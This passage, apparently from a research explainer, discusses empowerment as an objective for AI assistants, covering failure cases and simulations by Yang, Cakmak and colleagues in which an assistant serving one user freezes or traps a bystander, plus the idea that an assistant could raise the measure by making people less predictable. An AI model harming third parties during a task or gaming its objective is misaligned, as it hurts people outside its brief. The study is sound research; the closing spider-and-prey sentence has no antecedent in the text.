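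Myers and colleagues prove that greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of people's average reward, provided the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof still relies on an assumption about the population, namely that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Suppose an assistant can unlock either one room that 90% of people want to enter or four rooms that the other 10% want. Counting the hallway, a person could then be in two places or five, for a maximum empowerment of 1 bit or 2.3 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would therefore unlock the four rooms, leaving 90% of people unable to enter the room they want.

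The measure also depends on how people currently behave, because actions that vary less can carry less information. Someone who chooses company half the time can have up to 1 bit of empowerment from that choice, someone who chooses it 99% of the time can have at most 0.08 bits, and someone who always chooses it has none. A person with firm preferences would therefore look almost powerless, and an assistant might increase the measure by making them less predictable instead of by helping them.

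People also want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. The researchers don't want an assistant to discourage that choice. Other wants don't concern control. Someone who hopes to be loved usually wants the other person to choose freely, so an assistant that gave them more influence over the other person's decision would spoil what they wanted.

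Conflicts between people also cause problems, because one person's options often depend on what others can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps one user while a bystander pursues their own goals in the same small grid. They generated 100 layouts for each set of assistant abilities. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

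| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but those in the last two are not. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to prevent it. The empowering assistant models the bystander as moving at random, so it has less reason to do this. An assistant could also cause harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way because the user had no reason to go there.

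These figures count any reduction in the bystander's empowerment, however small, and the grids are only five squares by five. They still show that an assistant can take away the bystander's options without making any mistake about the user, so a better model of the user wouldn't prevent this.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, but they note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The assistant that keeps live prey available to the spiders would also have to weigh the prey's interests against the spiders'.
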